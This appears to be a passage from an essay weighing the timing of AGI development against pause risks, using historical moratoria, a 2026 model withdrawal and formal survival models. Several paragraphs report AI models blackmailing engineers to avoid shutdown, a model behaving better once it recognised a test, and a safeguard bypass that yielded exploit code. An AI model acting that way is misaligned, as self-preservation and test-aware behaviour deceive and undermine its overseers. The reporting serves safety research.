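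Any figure for the share of nanotechnology risk that AGI would remove would be invented. An AGI might be the only thing able to build a defence in time against a surprise attack by replicators. But AGI might also be what makes replicators possible, in which case delaying it would delay the threat too. The share could therefore be large even if a short delay did little harm.

A rough calculation from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts suggests that, if AI greatly helped amateurs, protected models and compulsory DNA screening would remove about two-thirds of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic. The share that only AGI could remove is at most the remaining third, because cleaner air, surveillance and stored vaccines would remove some of that third, and an AGI would still have to wait for factories and trials. Freely available models would leave more of the risk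 in place, because AI companies' safeguards do not cover them.

The share of protection that depends on advanced AI is probably higher for the worst threats. Respirators and vaccines might well contain a severe flu, but they would not save farmland from mirror bacteria, and an AGI might find a countermeasure that people would miss. Refusing to create these bacteria is still the better protection, as long as everybody refuses.

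Ord's estimate of the existential risk from engineered pandemics works out to about 0.034% a year. If a third of that risk could be removed only with AGI, each year of delay would add about 0.011 percentage points, or about 1 chance in 9,000. If the share were two-thirds, each year would add about 0.023 points.

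## What a delay would achieve: past moratoria and present safety research

A delay makes AGI safer only if developers comply with it and safety researchers use the time well. Scientists and governments have restrained dangerous research before, which provides some evidence about compliance. Evidence on how quickly AI is becoming safer is newer and harder to interpret.

### Three earlier restraints

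In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. They worried about giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and about putting genes from cancer-causing viruses into bacteria that might infect people. Nobody could enforce the request, but no laboratory is known to have defied it. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments.

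The recombinant DNA moratorium of 1974–75 is the best example of a pause that produced safety measures. It lasted about seven months, and scientists ended it with a plan that included using weakened bacteria unable to survive outside the laboratory. The original fears later looked exaggerated, and US officials began relaxing the rules at the end of 1978. Compliance was also easier than it would be for AI, because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public grants, and nobody was selling a product. Compliance weakened once laboratories began to compete. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA that regulators had not yet certified. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

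The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, permanently bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union helped to found the treaty and then secretly expanded its own weapons programme into the largest in history. Much of the programme was run by Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 aroused suspicion, but Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected in 1989. Most other members seem to have complied, so the treaty probably reduced the number of countries with biological weapons, even though it did not stop the Soviet programme.

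In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses deadlier or more contagious in mammals. It asked researchers who already had grants to stop voluntarily. The pause initially halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later let ten continue. It did not apply to research funded by other governments or private donors. Officials also had to decide which experiments the pause covered. In 2016 the NIH accepted that it did not cover work on hybrid bat coronaviruses that the agency was helping to fund in Wuhan. Critics later disputed that judgement. The government ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing risky proposals one by one.

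| Restraint | Scope | Length | Compliance | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA pause | Certain experiments, worldwide | About 7 months | No known violations | Safety rules, then a return to work |
| Biological Weapons Convention | All biological weapons, in member countries | Since 1975 | Large secret Soviet violation | Probably fewer national programmes |
| Gain-of-function pause | US funding for work on three kinds of virus | 3 years and 2 months | Projects stopped, but ten won exemptions | Case-by-case review in the United States |

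AGI resembles none of these cases closely. The recombinant DNA pause, like the more recent call against mirror life, succeeded in a small field with little money at stake. AI is a huge industry, and governments see it as a source of military power. That makes the weapons treaty the more worrying precedent, especially since AI also has paying customers, which biological weapons never had. But training the most capable AI models takes enormous data centres, which are harder to hide than a weapons laboratory that can pass for a vaccine plant.

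### Goertzel and Pitt's prediction

In 2012 Goertzel and Pitt argued that governments were very unlikely to ban AGI. They considered the periods before and after an "AGI Sputnik moment", an achievement that would convince the public and politicians that useful human-level AGI was close. After that moment, some countries might want a ban, but others would push ahead because the benefits would be obvious. Diplomats would negotiate slowly while the technology advanced quickly. Cheating on a ban would also be harder to detect than a nuclear test, which other countries can observe from a distance.

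To ban AGI research before the Sputnik moment, governments would have to separate it from the ordinary AI in search engines, trading systems and video games. Goertzel and Pitt knew of no test that could do this. A workshop of about a dozen AGI experts had recently tried to devise one and failed to agree. Goertzel and Pitt considered the idea that a modern government would try to hold back the AI already in use "remote and absurd".

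They also thought a failed ban could be worse than none. If cooperative countries obeyed it and "rogue nations" did not, AGI would arrive somewhat later, but its first builders would probably care less about ethics. They allowed that if a severe technical obstacle stalled progress after the Sputnik moment, governments might have time to set up treaties like those on nuclear weapons.

### The withdrawal of June 2026

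On 12 June 2026, the US government did what Goertzel and Pitt had thought absurd. Anthropic had released two versions of its newest model three days earlier. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of trusted partners working on cyber defence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that an export-control order barred all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, so it switched both models off for everyone.

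Researchers at Amazon had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, and the government had learned of it. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. It trained a new filter that blocks the method more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were available again the next day, though Mythos 5 only to approved organisations.

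A government can therefore stop a leading AI model within hours, at least when one company runs it on servers it controls. The order named two products, so it did not have to define which systems it covered. A ban on AGI would need such a definition, because it would have to cover systems that nobody has built yet.

The prediction about other countries was more accurate. Shen (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* that the Beijing company Zhipu launched its new flagship model one day after the shutdown and stressed that it was fully open. Businesses around the world began to reconsider their dependence on American AI. Thorbecke adds in *Anthropic’s retreat is a win for Chinese open-source AI* that Zhipu's shares surged and that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, called for his country to "build out and diversify". Zhipu must have been developing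 its model long before the order, so the order brought it customers but did not prompt the model's development. Thorbecke also thinks the gap between the best American and Chinese models had been widening that year, so users who switched were mostly moving to less capable models.

The episode is only a partial test, because the government restricted access to finished models but did not forbid training new ones. It lasted less than three weeks, too short for research to move abroad. It also caused one of the harms Bostrom expects from pauses, leaving people to face existing dangers without help from better AI. Mythos 5 was meant to help defenders find software flaws, and the order took it away from them for at least two weeks, while attackers still had the weaker models that could find the flaws described in Amazon's report.

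The government has kept some of this control. The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on the release of future models. OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the official framework for new models is voluntary in name only. A government that can delay one release could delay others for longer, although requiring a licence to release a model is a much weaker measure than an international ban on building one.

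### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most of the serious ones fall into five groups:

- Evasion. Work continues in secret or moves to less scrupulous developers and less cooperative countries. Accusations of cheating could themselves start a conflict.
- Militarisation. A pause with an exemption for national security pushes AI out of civilian companies and into military programmes, with more interest in destructive uses and less public oversight.
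- Accumulated computing power. Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, so AI advances explosively when it ends. In the extreme case, people could by then run dangerous models on home computers, and nobody could control them.
- Permanence. A short pause hardens into a ban that lasts for ever, or the authority that enforces it becomes totalitarian.
- Longer exposure. Humanity spends more time facing the AI it already has, along with dangers unrelated to AI, without help from anything better.

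The other items on the list are mostly political. People might pause too early, see no benefit, and refuse to pause again when it would matter more. Badly written rules could keep companies busy with paperwork that does nothing for safety.

Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of these failures is, and some make others less likely. A pause that nobody can evade avoids the problem of secret programmes but is the most likely to become permanent, whereas one that is easy to evade is unlikely to last for ever because somebody would build AGI anyway. He recognises this trade-off and is most comfortable with a single leading developer using its lead over rivals to pause. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. It is also short, because he puts the current lead at only a few months.

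The danger from accumulated computing power depends on what the pause covers. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, then after a ten-year pause on training alone, a developer with the same budget could train a model with 16 times as much computing power, and many more groups could afford to try. In 2012, Goertzel and Pitt used similar reasoning to argue for starting serious work on AGI early, while slow hardware would keep progress gradual enough for ethical research to keep up. They wrote that AGI was in no danger of advancing faster than research on its ethics. Few people would say so today, and much of the fast hardware they wanted to get ahead of now exists.

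### What supporters of a treaty reply

Supporters of a treaty mostly accept that a partial pause could backfire, and conclude that the pause should be wider. Yudkowsky and Soares want the ban to cover the training of large models, computing infrastructure and research into better algorithms, so that less progress would accumulate. They suggest that nobody should be allowed to run more than eight of the most advanced 2024 chips without international monitoring. Their ban would also apply to governments, which would remove the military exemption, at least formally.

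Supporters of a delay argue that the chip supply would make evasion harder. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced chips used for AI, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest features. Inspectors could follow the chips from the factory to the data centre, which was never possible with bacteria. This is a good argument for now, but it gets weaker if better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips. A ban on research into algorithms would be much harder to police, since the research can be done on a whiteboard.

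China and the United States would also have to want a treaty. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American attempt to win could provoke such a race. Either country might then lose the race, end up in a war, or build something that nobody can control. If they are right, each side has a selfish reason to slow down as long as the other does too. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side might struggle to tell whether the other was complying.

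The risk that a delay becomes permanent is harder to address. Bostrom compares the problem to a swimmer who keeps resolving to enter cold water and keeps deciding to wait a little longer. Even if nobody is inconsistent in this way, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, and their successors may feel the same. One remedy is to agree in advance on what would end the ban. A public statement organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025 called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be built safely. This condition is vague, and a determined minority of scientists could keep it from ever being met. Yudkowsky and Soares propose no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

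Many defences against plagues and cyberattacks do not need AGI, and a treaty could leave people free to build them during a delay. A treaty that stopped stronger models before their release would also prevent some new dangers, but it would not affect the open models that attackers already have.

### Is AI becoming safer?

Even a pause that everyone obeyed would achieve little if safety research made no progress during it. Some of the best recent evidence of progress comes from attempts to fix a fault that Anthropic found in 2025. When it put models from many developers into fictional dilemmas, they sometimes behaved very badly, for instance by blackmailing engineers who were about to shut them down.

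Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models. Training on dilemmas much like those in the test improved the models' test scores but not their results on separate audits of their behaviour. Training them to give people good advice about ethical dilemmas worked better. It cut the models' misbehaviour on one test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the dilemma oneself. Training on documents explaining the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AIs behaving well, also helped.

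In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended principles before the usual alignment training. Two models given identical alignment training could then end up with different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on. Researchers are therefore learning to influence how a model generalizes from its training, as well as how it acts in the cases they anticipated.

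This is progress on present models. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an Anthropic researcher judges most of them "pretty well aligned" but warns that the harder problem is still unsolved.

Good test results can also be misleading. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about research on the inner workings of models, describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. The model had recognised that it was being tested and behaved much better as a result. A badly aligned model that knew when it was being tested would get the same score as a perfectly aligned one.

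### Why there is no yearly rate

To decide how long to wait, it would help to know how much a year of safety work lowers the chance that launching AGI ends in catastrophe. These findings measure only how often present models misbehave in particular situations, and nobody knows how to convert that into the probability that a future AGI causes a catastrophe.

If misbehaviour on a test falls from 20% to 2% in a year, the risk from AGI might also have fallen by 90%. But it might be unchanged, because the models have learned to recognise the test, or higher, because the newer models can do more damage when they do misbehave.

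The models also keep changing. To measure the effect of a pause, researchers would have to stop making AI more capable, keep working on safety, and compare the risk before and after. The closest thing to such an experiment is the June withdrawal, when Anthropic and the government spent 18 days improving the safeguards on a finished model. The result was a better filter against one known trick, which provides some evidence about misuse but almost none about whether the model's own goals are safe.

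AI may also speed up its own development, which would leave less time for safety research. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of this may already be visible, because AI coding agents now play a crucial part in AI engineering. If the pace of AI progress doubled, safety researchers who expected to have four years before AI reached a dangerous level of capability would have two. AI may speed up their work too, but nobody knows whether it will do so by as much.

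McAleese's figure of one percentage point a year therefore remains a guess. On the expert estimates of risk discussed earlier, waiting is worthwhile if a year of work removes at least 1% to 2% of the AI risk. That is probably a low bar for a whole research field, but a field that mostly taught models to pass tests could fail to meet it, or even increase the danger by making developers overconfident.

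### Whether to delay early or late

Researchers also disagree about when extra time would be most useful. If they can learn what they need from theory and present models, a pause now would be as useful as a later one, and easier to maintain before AGI is within reach. If they need to study the advanced systems themselves, most of an early pause would be wasted.

Bostrom favors a late delay because he expects safety to improve fastest in the first weeks and months after AGI exists. He assumes that progress then stays fast for about another year, drops back to its earlier, moderate rate for several years, and finally becomes very slow. He uses this schedule to calculate the best launch date, though he has no data for the later stages and could not have any.

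*Alignment is not solved* gives a reason to expect the fast stage. It argues that if people could work out how to align a superintelligence, an automated researcher as capable as a person could too, and that such a researcher is now close. By the end of 2025 Claude was writing almost all of the research code for Anthropic's alignment team, which had written most of it by hand at the start of the year. The argument assumes that the automated researcher is trustworthy. If it might not be, people need a way to check it, and tests work poorly for this when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

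Anthropic's work on the blackmail problem supports late delay in another way. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude 4 was the first model family whose alignment the company assessed during training, and that this kind of misbehaviour was one of several problems found. Researchers then tried to fix it. They can study a fault directly only once some model has it, and more capable models may have faults that present ones lack.

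Yudkowsky and Soares see more danger in the difference between weak and strong systems. If methods that work on weak systems fail on the first one powerful enough to kill everyone, there may be no chance to learn from the mistake. The period Bostrom expects to be the most productive would then also be the most dangerous. He proposes testing the system under tight controls before deploying it widely, but this helps only if the controls hold against one that may be cleverer than their designers.

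A late pause is also harder to keep, because people would have to resist using an extremely valuable machine. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a one-year pause now would cut the launch risk by 2% of its present level and has an 80% chance of holding, while a one-year pause with a finished AGI would cut the risk by 30%. If a pause that fails achieves nothing, the late pause reduces the expected risk more as long as it has more than about a 5% chance of holding. If the late pause would cut the risk by only 5%, it needs more than a 32% chance. The choice depends on how large the burst of progress would be, which nobody knows, and on how likely the late pause is to hold.

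The two policies are compatible unless an early pause exhausts the public's patience. But a leader with a few months' head start could not alone hold back a finished AGI for a year. Bostrom suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. The two governments would have to train the inspectors and settle the terms beforehand, since a few months would be very little time to negotiate.

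## Models that maximise humanity's chance of survival

If nobody knows how fast AI is becoming safer, researchers cannot use a model to work out how long to wait for AGI, but they can use one to see which guesses matter and what follows from them. The simplest models of timing maximise only humanity's chance of long-run survival and give no weight to enjoying the benefits of AGI sooner.

### Why count only survival?

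Bostrom gave the best-known reason for putting survival ahead of speed in a 2003 paper on what is lost by delaying space settlement. He first set out the case against delay. Stars are burning whether or not anyone uses their energy, and he estimated that each second of delay in settling the surrounding galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. A utilitarian, who wants as much total well-being as possible, therefore seems to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

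The conclusion reverses once failure is possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could realistically cause lasts for years or decades. If the future could last a billion years, raising the chance of having it by one percentage point is worth as much as ten million years of it. Bostrom concluded that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, a 30-year pause would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only a thousandth of a percentage point.

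This argument works only if the survivors are safe afterwards. If an extinction risk of 0.1% a year remained forever, humanity could expect to last only about another 1,000 years, and raising the chance of survival by one percentage point would add only about ten expected years. Philosophers call the claim that risk is high now but will later become extremely low the "time of perils" hypothesis. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad examined three arguments for it and found none convincing. A beneficial AGI might end this period of high risk, but then the value of waiting for a safe one would depend entirely on how thoroughly it reduced the risk.

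Someone who cares mainly about people alive today has a different reason to hurry, because many of them will die during a long wait.

### The condition for waiting

Binder's 2021 model takes survival as the only goal. Humanity faces a background hazard *h*, and an AGI launched at time *t* would be aligned with probability *a*(*t*). An aligned AGI ends all danger for good, and an unaligned one kills everyone. To succeed, humanity has to survive until the launch and the AGI then has to be aligned, so the chance of success is

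*P*(*t*) = *S*(*t*) × *a*(*t*),

where *S*(*t*) is the chance of surviving until *t*. The hazard wears survival down at the rate *S*′ = −*hS*, where the prime means the rate of change. The chance of success therefore changes at the rate

*P*′ = *S* × (*a*′ − *ha*).

Waiting helps as long as *a*′/*a*, the proportional growth rate of the chance of alignment, is greater than *h*, the rate at which the hazard reduces the chance of survival. The best time to launch is when the two rates are equal.

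To get numbers, Binder supposed that safety work removes a constant share *k* of the remaining AI risk each year. If the risk is *r*, then *a* = 1 − *r* and *a*′ = *kr*. The condition becomes *kr* = *h*(1 − *r*), which gives

*r* = *h*/(*h* + *k*).

This is the highest launch risk worth accepting. It does not depend on how risky launching AGI would be today, which affects only how long it takes to reach that level. The table assumes that AGI launched now would carry a 20% risk and that *k* is 10% a year.

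| Background hazard per year | AI risk at launch | Wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.034% (Ord's engineered pandemics alone) | 0.3% | 41 years | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 30 years | 96% |
| 1% | 9% | 8 years | 84% |
| 2.5% or more | 20% | None | 80% |

Launching AGI immediately maximises humanity's chance of survival only if the background hazard is at least 2.5% a year. That is almost 30 times the yearly rate implied by Ord's three largest categories of non-AI risk.

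The exact launch date matters less than it appears from the table. With a hazard of 0.1%, launching ten years too early or too late lowers the chance of success by less than one percentage point, whereas launching today instead of in 30 years lowers it by 16 points.

Binder also showed that if the background hazard never falls below some fixed level above zero, it is always right to launch eventually, however dangerous AGI remains. Such a hazard is certain to destroy humanity in the end, so any gamble is better than waiting for ever. Launching today would succeed 80% of the time, so the wait should also not be so long that the chance of surviving it falls below 80%. That limit is 223 years at a hazard of 0.1% a year and 22 years at 1%.

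The model treats all successes as equally good and leaves out outcomes worse than extinction. It also assumes that anyone who tries to build AGI succeeds, although Binder pointed out that this makes no difference if little is lost when an attempt fails.

### When the launcher is not humanity

A government or company may care more about its own survival than about humanity's. A state that fears a nuclear attack faces a higher hazard than humanity does, because a war could destroy the state and leave many people alive elsewhere. If it estimates its own hazard at 1% a year when humanity's is 0.1%, it will accept a 9% risk from launching AGI instead of 1%.

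Binder concluded from this that publishing a safety technique could increase existential risk. Suppose the technique cuts the launch risk from 12% to 8%. The government now launches at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk falls to 1%.

In the example, ordinary safety progress would have brought the risk down to 9% in about three years without the technique, and the government would have launched then, at a slightly higher risk. Publication therefore does harm only if something, such as a treaty, would have restrained the government during those years. That is possible, but it is a much narrower worry than it first appears.

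### Partial protection and dangerous decades

Binder assumed that an aligned AGI removes the whole background hazard. Defences that need no AGI, and threats that AGI could not stop, both make this too generous. The model is easy to extend. Suppose AGI removes only a fraction *f* of the hazard, and the aim is to survive until some fixed date *T*. After the launch, a hazard of (1 − *f*)*h* remains. The chance of success is then

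*a*(*t*) × e^(−*fht*) × e^(−(1 − *f*)*hT*).

The last factor does not depend on the launch date, so it cannot affect the choice. What is left is Binder's problem with *fh* in place of *h*. (The fixed date is necessary because a hazard that lasted for ever would make the chance of survival zero.)

If a third of Ord's pandemic risk could be removed only by AGI, the relevant hazard is about 0.011% a year. The acceptable launch risk then falls to about 0.1%, and the wait grows to 52 years. Each halving of *f* adds roughly seven years.

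The hazard may also jump if a new kind of weapon becomes available. Suppose it is 0.1% a year until year 10, then 3% a year for a while, then 0.1% again. Under Binder's condition, humanity should launch at year 10, because AI risk has fallen to about 7% and a 3% hazard justifies accepting up to 23%. But the condition compares launching now only with waiting slightly longer. If the dangerous period lasts one year, humanity does better to wait and launch at about year 30, with a 93% chance of success instead of 92%. If the period lasts more than about 19 months, it is better to launch just before it begins.

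This is the strongest form Goertzel's case can take in a model that counts only survival. It requires that people foresee a period of very high danger and that AGI would end that period.

### McAleese's straight line

McAleese guesses that AI risk starts at 50% and falls by one percentage point a year. The starting figure is a compromise between Ord's 10%, which allows for a great deal of future work, and the risk of 90% or more that McAleese thought an AGI built without any alignment research might carry.

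He said the one-point figure could come from estimating either what a year of research achieves or how long alignment would take to solve, which he put at about 50 years. These are the same guess, since 50 points at one point a year takes 50 years.

He thought the guess only had to be within a factor of ten, because existential risks differ by several orders of magnitude. That is accurate enough for asteroids, nuclear war and the other dangers that make up his 0.003% a year. If these were the only alternative to AI risk, he thought humanity could delay AGI for 1,000 years, which would add about 3% risk in total.

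It works less well for new technologies, whose risk averages 0.083% a year on his figures. If his guess about safety work is ten times too high, a year of delay removes only about 2.4 times as much risk as it adds. If the danger were also moderately concentrated in the next few decades, delay would add more risk than it removes.

The assumption that AI risk falls in a straight line is a larger problem than the number. Under Binder's condition, it nearly reduces the choice to launching now or waiting the full 50 years. The ratio *a*′/*a* starts at 2% a year and falls only to 1% by the time the risk reaches zero, so with any constant hazard below 1% a year, it is best to wait until there is no AI risk left. If instead each year removes 2% of the remaining risk, the first year is almost identical, and nothing observed this year could distinguish the two cases. But with a hazard of 0.083% a year,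 the best launch date is now 126 years away, at an AI risk of 4%.

McAleese also suggested that hurrying might be right if other new technologies carried more total risk than AI. But the case for waiting also depends on how much research could reduce the AI risk. If the risk were 90% and no research could reduce it, there would be no reason to wait. A one-year delay would be well worthwhile if the risk were only 5% but a year of work could halve it.

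An earlier post, *differential technological development some early thinking*, applied a simple model to the 2008 Oxford survey and found that speeding up advanced AI could easily reduce humanity's exposure to the most extreme risks. Binder's condition shows how that could be right. The survey's medians imply a hazard of roughly 0.17% a year from causes other than AI. If AGI carries a 5% risk, as the median respondent thought, waiting improves humanity's chance of survival only if safety work removes more than about 3.3% of that risk each year. McAleese's guess amounts to 2% a year, which is below that threshold. So people who think AI is fairly safe, and that research makes it safer only slowly, can consistently argue for speeding it up.

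### Growing out of danger

All these calculations take the background hazard as given. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) examine how that hazard changes as technology in general advances, and whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely in the long run.

Suppose humanity has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a hazard of 0.2% a year. At the present pace the stage lasts 50 years, and the hazard adds up to about 10%. If progress were twice as fast, the stage would last 25 years and the total would be about 5%. More generally, the total hazard is

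∫ δ(*A*)/*v*(*A*) d*A*,

where δ(*A*) is the yearly hazard at technology level *A* and *v*(*A*) is the speed at which society passes through that level. Raising the speed lowers the total. If advanced technology never becomes safe, the total is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed. In this simple version, therefore, speed either helps or makes no difference.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that growing wealth gives a reason to expect safety later. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and their lives are worth more, so they will give up more consumption for safety. Existential risk can therefore rise for a time and then fall, even if every new technology adds danger. They call this pattern an existential risk Kuznets curve, after similar curves economists have drawn for pollution.

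The yearly risk of catastrophe falls fast enough for humanity to survive only if each doubling of consumption adds less to well-being than the last, which many economists think is realistic. If each doubling adds the same amount, the risk still declines, but so slowly that catastrophe is certain in the end.

In one illustrative simulation, existential risk is about 0.1% a year today and starts to fall in about 25 years, giving humanity a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. A sudden advance equal to ten years of progress raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

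The result depends on several conditions, which the paper sets out clearly:

- **Balanced progress.** Protective technologies have to speed up along with dangerous ones. In one of the paper's examples, speeding up only the dangerous part lowers the chance of survival to zero.
- **Good policy.** Governments have to respond to danger roughly as a sensible planner would, or at least start to do so eventually. A severe and lasting failure of policy could make slower progress safer.
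- **Risk from having technologies.** The danger has to come mainly from living with a technology, as it does with nuclear weapons. If it comes from developing one, speed may not help.

The last condition matters most for AGI. Suppose the yearly danger from developing technology is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power *ζ* (zeta). Without a policy response, doubling the speed multiplies the total risk by 2^(*ζ* − 1). If *ζ* is 0, the total risk halves. If *ζ* is 1, speed makes no difference, because each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens. If *ζ* is 2, for example because people who hurry make more mistakes, the total risk doubles. Good policy can make faster progress safer than this, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that the overall effect remains ambiguous.

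Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in a later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Some readers greatly overstate this finding. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a post on a business site, tells executives that risk is "outrun" rather than removed by waiting. Yet it quotes the paper's explanation that faster growth increases transition risk if danger rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments.

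The model is a good argument against stopping all technology forever, because at a risk of 0.1% a year humanity would have only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years. But it is a weak argument against delaying AGI for ten years, since most other technology, including vaccines and better software, would keep advancing, and much of AGI's own danger comes from its launch. Even stopping all technology for ten years, at the simulation's present hazard, would lower the chance of survival by only about 0.65 percentage points. If launching AGI carries a 10% risk, safety researchers could make up for that loss by cutting the risk to 9%.

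### Models from 2025 and 2026

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies a version of Binder's condition to the last stretch before very advanced AI. In Gan's model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, making its AI more capable, and safety research. Its current AI system is dangerous for as long as it operates, and each advance adds further danger. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, and knowledge gained early protects every later system.

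The value of a short pause, per month, is

*mA* − *w*.

Here *m* is the safety knowledge gained in a month, *A* is the total hazard still ahead, and *w* is the monthly hazard of staying with the current model. Waiting another month is worthwhile if what the company learns removes more future hazard than the wait adds.

The numbers come from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, the transition from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that dominates top experts at virtually all intellectual work takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The group thinks a strict safety regime could lower that chance to about 40%. Gan treats the regime as a 12-month pause at the start, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard.

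On these figures, a month's pause at the beginning removes about 50 times as much risk as it adds. The benefit then falls, and after month 15.9 a pause adds more risk than it removes, because the current model is already very dangerous and little hazard remains ahead for new knowledge to reduce. This favours pausing earlier than Bostrom recommends. The best time to start moves to month 9.2 if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of what researchers learn at the start is useless by then. A pause at that point leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for a pause at the start, so the timing matters much less than whether there is a pause at all. Bostrom's late pause could also do better than this if developers can keep a finished AGI from doing harm while they study it.

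Gan leaves out plagues and other dangers unrelated to AI. Adding them changes almost nothing here, because Ord's largest categories other than AI add up to a risk of less than 0.01% a month, and a month's pause at the start reduces risk by more than 1,500 times that amount. If the AI Futures Project is even roughly right about AI, these other dangers are no reason to avoid a short early pause. But the 75% is a judgement, and so is the effect of the safety regime, which the 8.3% is based on.

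Slowing down can do harm if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, a rule that reserves most computing power for customers and safety research, and so delays the final system by a year, would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model. Even then, a complete 12-month stop at the start would lower the chance by 4.7 points, because computing power would keep growing during the stop and the company would afterwards pass through the most dangerous stages faster. Accumulated computing power is usually considered a danger of pausing. It reduces the risk here only because an advance is assumed to be no more dangerous when it happens quickly. If haste causes mistakes, the stop could raise the risk instead.

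Governments might want to promise both a limit on danger and a limit on delay. In Gan's scenario, the final system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the proposed limit allows if the company had no safety knowledge. The company would need at least 17 months to close that gap, even if it devoted all its computing power to safety. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, a government would have to choose between the two promises, because no policy could meet the danger limit without delaying some stage of development by more than a year.

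Other recent models focus on rivalry. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes two states racing to AGI, where the chance of an aligned system depends on how long they test it, and deploying with no testing almost guarantees misalignment. The paper leaves the best date for deployment to future research. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies increases both total speed and the risk of doom if AGI arrives. They also find that when the market is large enough, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

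In a race like that, a company that expects to lose by waiting may spend its time speeding up development, so a year could pass with very little safety research. Binder's *k* then depends on politics and markets as well as on how hard alignment is.

Some economists reject survival as the only goal. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) examines how much existential risk is acceptable in exchange for faster growth in consumption. It still concludes that society is spending far too little on AI safety.

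### Which inputs drive the answers

In Binder's model, the background hazard affects the launch date less than one might expect given how uncertain it is. Raising the hazard about thirtyfold, from 0.034% to 1% a year, shortens the wait from 41 years to 8. Doubling today's AI risk adds only seven years to the wait.

The next table shows the effect of different rates of safety progress, with the starting AI risk kept at 20% and the background hazard at 0.1% a year.

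| Share of remaining AI risk removed per year | AI risk at launch | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 18 years |
| 10% | 1% | 30 years |
| 2% | 5% | 72 years |
| 1% | 9% | 79 years |
| 0.5% | 17% | 36 years |
| 0.4% or less | 20% | None |

As alignment research progresses more slowly, the optimal wait first gets longer, because researchers need more time to make AGI acceptably safe. Once progress falls below about 1% a year, any further slowing shortens the optimal wait, which soon drops to zero. Two people who agree that alignment research is going badly can therefore disagree about whether to wait most of a century or launch today. The choice makes little difference near the bottom of the table, where waiting 36 years at 0.5% progress a year raises the chance of success by less than half a percentage point.

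Some of the risk may also be impossible to remove through research. Suppose the launch risk can never fall below 5%, and research removes 10% of the risk above that level each year. With the same starting risk and hazard, the best wait is still about 28 years, but the risk at launch is 6% instead of 1%.

With a permanent risk of that kind, the best decision depends on whether the background hazard will ever fall. Binder concludes that humanity should always launch eventually, but this assumes that the hazard never goes away. If vaccines, clean air and secure software cut the total remaining hazard over the whole future to 3%, and the risk from AGI could never be reduced below 5%, humanity would have the best chance of survival if it never launched AGI.

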